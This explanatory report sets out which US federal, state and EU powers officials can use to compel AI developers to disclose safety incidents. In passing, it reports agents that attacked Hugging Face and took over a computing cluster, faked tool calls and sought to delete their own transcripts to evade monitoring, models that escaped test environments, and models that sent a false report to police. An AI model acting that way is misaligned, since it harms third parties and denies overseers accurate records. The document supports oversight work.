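|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating a possible violation | Can be a study with no suspected violation |
| Who authorises it | One commissioner signs, under a Commission resolution | The commissioners normally vote on the orders |
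| What the FTC can demand | Documents, objects, written answers and sworn oral testimony | Reports and written answers, usually with supporting documents |
| Penalty before a court order | None | About $700 a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default |
| Usual result | A closed file, a settlement or a lawsuit | A public report, sometimes followed by investigations |

The FTC's latest 6(b) study, on personalised pricing, shows how the orders work. On 28 October 2026, its two commissioners voted to send orders to nine companies. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* says the companies had to discuss the orders with FTC staff within 14 days and answer within 45. The orders defined "document" to include chats, material on employees' own devices and content in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. An order to an AI developer should use the same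 definition, because engineers may well have discussed an incident in such tools.

The FTC also complained that it had questioned only consultancies in its previous pricing study and so "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". Officials investigating AI developers could make the same mistake by relying on outside reviewers, who know only what the developer showed them.

### Objecting to a demand

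A company that objects to a CID or a 6(b) order must first raise its objections with FTC staff. It can then petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The commissioners who authorised the demand also decide the petition, so most companies do better by negotiating. The FTC also publishes these petitions, so a company under a secret investigation reveals the investigation by filing one.

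If the petition fails, the company can still refuse to comply and leave the FTC to seek enforcement in a federal district court, but judges seldom side with the company. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), judges should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The case concerned special reports under section 6(b). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later demanded detailed reports to check that they had obeyed. The producers refused, but the Court sided with the FTC. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to be sure that nobody is breaking the law.

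An FTC demand for OpenAI's logs of the July attack would probably pass this test if the investigation also covered what the company had told customers about safety. A demand for all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in August would be weaker. The company would still have to show that complying would seriously disrupt its business, the standard that the federal appeals court in Washington set in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977). A developer's best argument might be that an unreleased model used only by its own staff has nothing to do with consumers, but judges usually decline to settle such questions until the agency has gathered the facts.

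Companies generally have to wait for the FTC to sue before they can make these arguments in court. One exception came in August 2025, when a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic might also claim retaliation, since Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But OpenAI received a similar demand on the same day as Anthropic, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

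### The October 2026 demands

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, one of the two groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the next morning that each CID was more than 50 pages long.

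The FTC asked for marketing materials alongside records of safety incidents and safeguards. Investigators building a deception case would want both, to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Anthropic's share prospectus. Neither demand appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FTC asked for raw logs, a count of incidents, or only policies and reports.

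Curi also reported that other AI organisations would receive demands later. METR would be an obvious recipient. It could hand over its notes, drafts of its report and any list of passages that OpenAI wanted removed. The FTC could then see what the published review left out, though developers might become more reluctant to invite outside reviewers.

On 26 October, 12 days after the demands for documents, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Staff had probably read few of the company's records when they decided to question its executives, but they can schedule the testimony for after they have read the documents. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but who did not name them.

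The FTC can compel testimony before its own staff, but it cannot compel Anthropic and OpenAI to testify before Congress, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said it could. The FTC can serve a demand on a named person, or require a company to choose people who can speak about listed topics. Witnesses testify under oath in a closed session and may have a lawyer present. If a witness refuses, the FTC has to go to court. A congressional committee that wants to question an executive needs its own invitation or subpoena. It can also ask the FTC for the transcript, which the agency must otherwise generally keep confidential.

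By early November the FTC had not announced any action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively. No further public steps seem to have followed by early December.

Infobae reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. The FTC can now test that claim against the companies' records. That conclusion would help the FTC in a consumer protection case, since a developer could not then easily blame its model.

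The FTC currently has little political independence. Both sitting commissioners are Republicans, and Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. A Democratic commissioner could not have stopped the CIDs, but could have publicly dissented if the investigation seemed to favour one company over another.

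Legislators can ask the FTC to investigate a company, as Representative Casar and 36 other House Democrats did in November over Google's treatment of schools that disable AI (Hendrix and Jackson list the letter). They are unlikely to see the results soon. At a Senate hearing in December, the FTC's head of consumer protection suggested that the agency was looking into the matter but would not discuss non-public investigations.

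### What earlier FTC inquiries obtained

The FTC sent OpenAI its first known civil investigative demand (CID) in 2023. The Washington Post published the 20-page document that July. The FTC asked whether OpenAI had harmed people through poor data security or false statements that ChatGPT made about them. It also asked how the company assessed risks before releasing a model, and about a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The FTC does not appear to have announced any result.

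In January 2024 the FTC began a 6(b) study of large technology companies' investments in AI developers. It sent orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). FTC staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 the agency sent orders about companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children, handled the contents of conversations and made money from keeping users engaged.

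All these inquiries concerned publicly available products or deals between companies. The 2026 CIDs also cover events during internal testing, which are closer to what legislators and state officials have been asking about. A CID is better for investigating a particular incident because the FTC can question witnesses and use their answers in a lawsuit. A 6(b) study would be better for telling the public how several developers monitor their models, and the FTC could use both.

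### The Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department has had a power better suited to safety reporting. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the President obtain information needed for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can also inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. Commerce has mostly used this power to survey industries that supply the military. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Commerce last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

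President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. He told Commerce to collect regular reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. (The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.) The companies had to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
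- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. Companies had to report a model even if they did not plan to release it, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, if its training had passed the threshold.

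Commerce said in January 2024 that it had begun collecting information, but published no details. That September it proposed a rule to make the duty permanent. Every quarter, companies would have to tell Commerce about qualifying training runs or clusters planned for the next six months and then answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

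Republicans had objected to the order from the start. At a House hearing reported by Axios, committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers said it moved the country towards a "permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce official, answered that it was only gathering information. Khan was right about what the order required, since no company needed Commerce's approval to train or release a model.

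No court has tested the legal case against using the Act in this way. Some critics said Congress meant the Act to increase production rather than restrict it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls this argument legally dubious but notes that earlier surveys each covered an industry at one point in time, while Biden wanted continuing reports. It also notes that when President George H. W. Bush renewed the Act in 1992, he objected to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business.

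Commerce could probably use the survey power again. Trump's revocation did not change the Act, and an older executive order had already delegated the power to Commerce, so the department might not need a new order. The Act's main powers were due to expire in September 2025, but the Congressional Research Service still listed compulsory surveys among Commerce's powers in 2026, which suggests that Congress had extended them. Anyone planning a survey should check the current expiry date.

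A one-time survey asking developers about the past year's incidents would be legally safest because it would closely resemble the earlier surveys. A permanent duty to report every new incident would be more useful but easier to challenge. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend either, but Republicans would then be adopting a method they had criticised.

### The cost of refusing

Congress set most of these penalties long before technology companies reached their present size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, or about $1,000 a second. The daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order is about $700, less than Anthropic's revenue in one second. Wilfully refusing a Defense Production Act demand carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, and the prison term would deter an executive more than the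 fine.

A court order makes the penalties for refusal much heavier, because judges can jail individuals and set daily contempt fines high enough to make a company comply. The main weakness of a civil investigative demand (CID) is the delay before a judge gets involved.

Lying to an agency is riskier for a developer than refusing to answer. The federal false-statements law applies to any matter within an agency's jurisdiction, though it covers only some dealings with Congress. Officials who receive a vague voluntary answer could therefore benefit from asking the same question in a civil investigative demand (CID), even if they expect few new documents.

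### The ten-respondent limit

Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act to protect people and businesses from excessive government forms. Before an agency asks ten or more of them the same questions within a year, it generally has to invite public comment for 60 days. It then has to seek approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, with another 30 days for comment. The whole process often takes six months or more. If an agency skips a required approval, nobody can be penalised for ignoring its questions.

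The FTC tends to stay below the limit. It sent five orders in its study of AI investments, eight in its first pricing study, seven on companion chatbots and nine in its second pricing study.

An agency that sent the same questions to every frontier AI developer might need approval even if there were only six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord. OMB's regulations presume that questions sent to all or most of an industry involve at least ten respondents. They also treat any reporting duty in a general rule as involving at least ten, no matter how few companies it covers.

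Agencies have several ways around the problem. The Act exempts FTC CIDs and investigations of specific companies, so the FTC can keep adding recipients to its current investigation. OMB can approve urgent requests faster, and Commerce has long held a general approval for its industry surveys. An agency could also ask each company different questions, but the answers would be harder to compare. This would be a serious drawback if officials wanted to know which developer had the most incidents, because each company might count something different.

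### Commerce, Justice, securities and cyber-incident powers

Commerce can also demand records under its export-control laws, including evidence of who abroad received controlled technology. It used these laws in June to restrict Anthropic's models. Officials could use them to investigate a leak of model weights to a foreign government, but would struggle to justify questions about a test run entirely inside an American company.

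The Justice Department has the strongest investigative tools. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to subpoena documents and witnesses, and a judge can approve a search if there is probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is on the premises. Prosecutors might find it hard to bring a case over the Hugging Face attack, because the main federal hacking law requires intentional access and they would need to prove what people at OpenAI intended. They can still investigate before they know what those people intended. Grand jury secrecy would generally prevent them from sharing the evidence with the FTC or another civil regulator without a court's permission.

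The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gets some information without asking for it, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose what investors need to know and can be sued for leaving it out. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus covers risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Many of these are general warnings, such as that a model could resist shutdown.

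Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against weight theft. The prospectus also describes four models that got out of their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. These failures closely resemble the four incidents Anthropic had described in July and August, although Almazora calls the failures previously undisclosed.

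Before a company lists its shares, SEC staff can ask it to expand or support its disclosures, and the SEC can subpoena companies when it suspects a violation. After listing, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. For a company worth about a trillion dollars, a dangerous near miss that cost nothing might not be material.

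A 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure will require covered companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours once CISA's final rule is in force. CISA can subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered most large information technology companies, probably including OpenAI. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, and only if it notices. OpenAI might have had to report that agents took over its own computing cluster on 19 July, but Hugging Face would have been responsible for reporting the attack on Hugging Face, if the rule covered it.

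| Agency | Subject-matter limit | Obtainable information | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices, and competition | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony, special reports | Court order, then contempt; small daily penalty under section 6(b) | Needs a link to consumers or competition; no clear power to test a model |
| Commerce, Defense Production Act | National defence, including the industries that support it | Surveys, records, inspections, testimony | Court order; fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | No AI reporting duty since 2025; powers expire unless Congress renews them |
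| Commerce, export controls | Exports and foreign access to controlled technology | Export records, users abroad, licence applications | Subpoenas, licence restrictions, civil and criminal penalties | Little help with purely internal incidents |
| Justice Department | Suspected federal crimes, plus some civil matters | Documents, testimony, material seized under a warrant | Contempt; search by force if necessary | Criminal intent is hard to prove; grand jury evidence is hard to share |
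| SEC | Securities offerings and information important to investors | Prospectuses, incident reports, documents and testimony | Court-enforced subpoenas, penalties, delay to a share listing | Near misses may not matter to investors |
| CISA | Serious cyber incidents at covered companies | Incident reports and follow-up answers | Subpoena, then a civil suit by the Justice Department | Depends on the final rule; the victim reports, not the developer whose model attacked it |

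## State attorneys general and state reporting laws

State attorneys general face much the same limit as the FTC, because they usually investigate technology companies under consumer protection law. But each can act without waiting for the federal government or other states. Three states have also passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents without being asked. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

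### Subpoenas under consumer protection law

States generally prohibit deceptive business practices and let their attorneys general demand documents and answers before deciding whether to sue. Like the FTC, an attorney general has reason to ask about safety testing if a developer's advertising may have differed from what its staff knew, even though no consumer took part in the tests.

The largest state investigation began before the July incidents. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general (Bernama, *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General*, 2026). According to an unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the subpoena covers advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, minors and seniors,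 deep learning models and internal company policies. Harvey also lists sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Most of these subjects concern ChatGPT's effect on its users. The subpoena might require OpenAI to hand over its safety policies, but probably not logs of agents attacking another company.

The investigation followed a December 2025 warning from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, which cited at least six deaths and called for new safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*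 (2026), OpenAI promised to respond "constructively." The states do not appear to have published the subpoena, and it is unclear what OpenAI has given them.

Alabama asked directly about the attack on Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). His office's 16 requests cover everyone involved in the testing, all documents about the intrusion, and any use of the ExploitGym hacking test. They also cover every other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorisation, with no start date. House members had asked OpenAI for a count of such incidents and did not receive one, but Alabama's staff could make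 their own count from the documents the state demanded.

The Alabama Attorney General's office also made it risky for OpenAI to leave things out. The company must hand over new information as it appears. If someone has destroyed a document, OpenAI must say who did it, when and why. An employee must swear in an affidavit that the answers are complete and "in no way misleading". An omission that carried little legal risk in OpenAI's letter to Representative Casar could make the affidavit false.

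OpenAI could still contest the demand. As The Next Web points out, none of the requests mentions Alabama or its consumers, and the subpoena states no penalty for ignoring it. OpenAI could also argue, as it could against the FTC, that an unreleased model has nothing to do with consumers.

The format rules may cause more trouble than the legal argument. The Alabama attorney general's office asks for most documents as images of letter-size pages, delivered on CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive. A transcript of one million tokens would fill roughly 1,500 such pages, and many of the transcripts that the METR and Redwood reviewers read were several times longer. Another instruction requires databases to be supplied in working form, with any keys needed to read them, and the office would benefit from insisting that OpenAI supply its logs that way. The blank affidavit still has the year 2025 printed on it,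 so staff probably adapted a standard form.

Marshall had already signed the fifteen-state letter of 3 August, which supplied much of the subpoena's wording. In that letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's office, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to pause tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could run them safely. They would have needed a court order to enforce either request.

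It is unclear what OpenAI gave Alabama by the 14 September deadline. The public often first learns what an investigation found from the attorney general's complaint, as with California's claim about losses of control.

### The October lawsuits

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. Six of the eight had signed the August letter, but these suits are mainly about ChatGPT. The states say OpenAI misled people about the chatbot's safety, and Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) describes claims that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product.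 OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them.

A state that sues a developer such as OpenAI can also get information through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. The state can obtain documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal to comply.

The evidence must be relevant to the states' claims, which could limit what these suits reveal about the July attack. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the complaints cite cybersecurity incidents among the states' concerns about how OpenAI manages risk. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge would find it hard to rule on that request without evidence of how well OpenAI controls its current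 models, so the states have a reasonable argument for seeing the incident records.

The cases differ in ways that affect what each state can ask. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, while West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies. Suing several companies makes it harder for OpenAI to say that the relevant records belong to a company outside the case.

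Florida is further ahead, having sued in June and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The Florida Attorney General said the state's prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 university shooting before opening a criminal investigation. Discovery usually takes many months, so the eight October suits may not produce much public evidence until well into 2027.

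### Three reporting laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same core template for their frontier AI laws. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must report any "critical safety incident". Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

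New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in the summer. The table's Illinois details come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and a summary from Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments.

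| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning of it |
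| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts | At regular intervals |
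| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to ask for more | None in the Act | Can write rules requiring more; each large developer must name a contact for official inquiries | Unclear |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report, but these laws penalize only large developers for failing to do so.

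In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue to collect penalties for failing to report. Sources disagree about who enforces the Illinois law. Carahsoft says that only the attorney general does, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the emergency management agency does too.

New York will also require large developers to register every two years, disclose their main owners and help pay for the new office. The contact they name must receive inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". A legislator or another state's official can therefore write to the contact, though the Act does not expressly require the contact to answer.

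### Did anyone report the 2026 incidents?

Only California's reporting duty was in force when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. It is unclear whether either company reported anything to the state. An OpenAI spokesman quoted by The Next Web said in August that the company would share its technical report with "relevant government authorities", but he did not name them or mention SB 53.

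Neither company necessarily had to report. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

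The first and third parts would not cover the Hugging Face attack unless somebody was hurt. The second probably would not cover it either, because the Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. These parts also would not cover the false homicide report that Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police unless someone was harmed.

The fourth part comes closest. OpenAI's agents faked some of their tool calls and looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. But the Act excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could say that it was testing the models' ability to attack computer systems, and that deception was part of the test. California could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure attacks on a target, not attacks on OpenAI's own monitoring. They could also disagree about whether the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

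If the attack qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 5 August at the latest, counting from its public announcement on 21 July. The public may never see such a report, because the Act exempts it from public-records requests. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of the reports it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the summary shows no reports, the definition may be too narrow, or companies may be reading it narrowly.

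New York's first annual summary is due a year later. The office must send it to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and to the chairs and ranking members of the technology committees. Legislators in the minority will therefore receive it without a chair's help.

### From a report to an investigation

An attorney general must suspect a violation before issuing a subpoena, but can then demand anything relevant to it. A report of an event defined in these laws could prompt that suspicion, so an attorney general's ability to use the subpoena power depends heavily on whether the office that receives the report passes it on.

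In California, an incident report needs only four things: the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the Act does not authorize it to demand logs or interview engineers.

California's Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In practice it would probably need to involve the attorney general to get information the developer did not want to give. New York's office has to consider sending reports to the attorney general, and it is expressly allowed to write rules requiring information after an incident. It could, for example, require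 the logs and a follow-up report within 30 days. The process is shortest in Illinois, where the attorney general gets the incident report directly and can decide at once whether to investigate.

California's attorney general can also hear from employees. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation of the Act. Such reports can help the state check whether a company is reporting everything it should. The protection does not cover disclosures to outside reviewers such as Greenblatt, who chatted with three OpenAI researchers before their dismissal.

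These laws are broad but may not cover every unreleased model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That fairly describes the companies covered, but New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If OpenAI built and tested an unreleased model entirely elsewhere, it could argue that New York had no right to information about it.

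### What auditors may let the states see

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires annual audits and sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication of the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor with good access could find an incident that the developer had missed or decided not to report. Officials could also request the audit specifically.

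California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, under which its Government Operations Agency will decide how to select and regulate independent organisations that assess the risks of AI models (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Both laws appear to regulate auditors more than they require developers to hire them.

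It is also unclear how much of an auditor's work California officials will be able to see. An analysis of an earlier version of the registry bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, describes an exception that let auditors disclose client information in response to an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. If the final law kept that exception, an agency could ask both the auditor and the developer and compare their answers. But the auditor could still decline, since the exception permitted disclosure without requiring it, so the agency might need a subpoena anyway.

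### The case for and against many state requesters

OpenAI faced demands from Alabama, California and the 42-state coalition within a few months, on top of those from Congress and the FTC. Having several offices ask questions has some advantages. Each office notices different things, and the coalition's questions about sycophancy, for example, would probably not have revealed what California says it learned about losses of control. State attorneys general also answer to their own voters, so an investigation can continue if the White House or the FTC loses interest. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

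A company may have to search the same records several times under different definitions of an incident. A coalition can reduce this problem by agreeing on one subpoena, as the 42 states did in June. Alabama sent its own subpoena, though by The Next Web's count it copied six of its requests almost word for word from the joint letter. If other signatories want the same documents, they could save everyone time by asking OpenAI to consent to Alabama sharing them.

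Expertise is also uneven. At least six states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, recommended hiring Kibler Fowler & Cave for the state's OpenAI investigation and any resulting lawsuit, citing the firm's experience in high-stakes and consumer protection cases. That experience will help in court, but the state will also need people who can read the agents' logs.

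Iowa would pay the firm a contingent fee, normally a share of what the state wins. This lets a small office take on a large company. It also gives the firm a reason to concentrate on evidence that could win money, and a near miss that harmed nobody may win very little in court.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Technology companies have generally preferred federal rules to state ones. ConsumerAffairs reported the argument that 50 sets of rules would hold back American companies competing with foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones. This argument is weaker for the three reporting laws, which share most of their definitions. They differ mainly in deadlines and recipients, and a developer could handle those differences by sending every state the same report within 72 hours.

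The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the order, and Illinois followed. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them by statute, and a court could strike down any that conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. It is unclear whether the Justice Department has challenged any of the three reporting laws.

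SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A developer might then report only to the federal government, because the federal standard does not have to require a copy for California. New York has a similar provision but requires that the state receive a copy at the same time. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the state might not learn of an incident covered by a secrecy clause in such a contract.

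The wording of any federal statute overriding state law would determine which state powers survived. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, the reporting duties could disappear while attorneys general kept their subpoena power under general consumer protection law. They could still demand records from OpenAI, but they would rely more on victims, journalists and the company itself to learn of anything worth investigating.

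## Requests under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Office holds nearly all the power to demand information about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. According to EP Think Tank (2026), a publication of the European Parliament's research service, only the AI Office can enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models. The Commission takes the formal decisions. By contrast, OpenAI had to deal with dozens of American officials in 2026, all with different powers.

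The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, 2026). It therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The file a provider must keep

Under Article 53, a provider (the Act's term for a developer) must write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, how the provider trained it, where the training data came from and how much computing power training used.

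Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also document their test results and any attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will.

A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Officials can therefore get the documentation without having to pursue the company abroad.

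The Act's duties have exceptions, so the official should check a model's type and release date before citing a duty. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that some open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

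Logs, incident counts and staff messages are not on the annex's list. An official has to ask for them separately.

### Writing the request

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying.

Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Office can use it to find out which records exist and what the company calls them. The dialogue is optional for the Office, so a company cannot insist on one to delay the request.

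The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also state the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no standard deadline, and a company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

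The main limit on an Article 91 request is its purpose, so the Commission could not use one to find out whether OpenAI had misled its investors. It could, however, ask for the count of unauthorised acts that House members failed to get. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce those risks, protect the models against attack and keep records of serious incidents. A count of agents that left their test environments would help show whether a company is meeting these requirements.

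The word "incomplete" matters too, because it lets the Commission fine a company for an omission.

### Running the model

The AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do this to check compliance if the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in which case it does not have to send a request for information first. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

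Detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission adopts a decision specifying the kind of access it wants, the conditions and the time limit. It can ask for:

- access through an API, the interface that other software uses to send a model prompts
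- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

The Commission can demand every level of access that a company's employees have, and perhaps more. No US agency clearly has this power. The Commission could access the weights without taking a copy.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This keeps the test questions secret, but it also removes logs that might show that someone had stolen an evaluator's password. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026), a technology industry association's comments on the draft rules, had called for better protection of models' integrity and security. The industry's point is reasonable, and the Commission should at least keep its own log.

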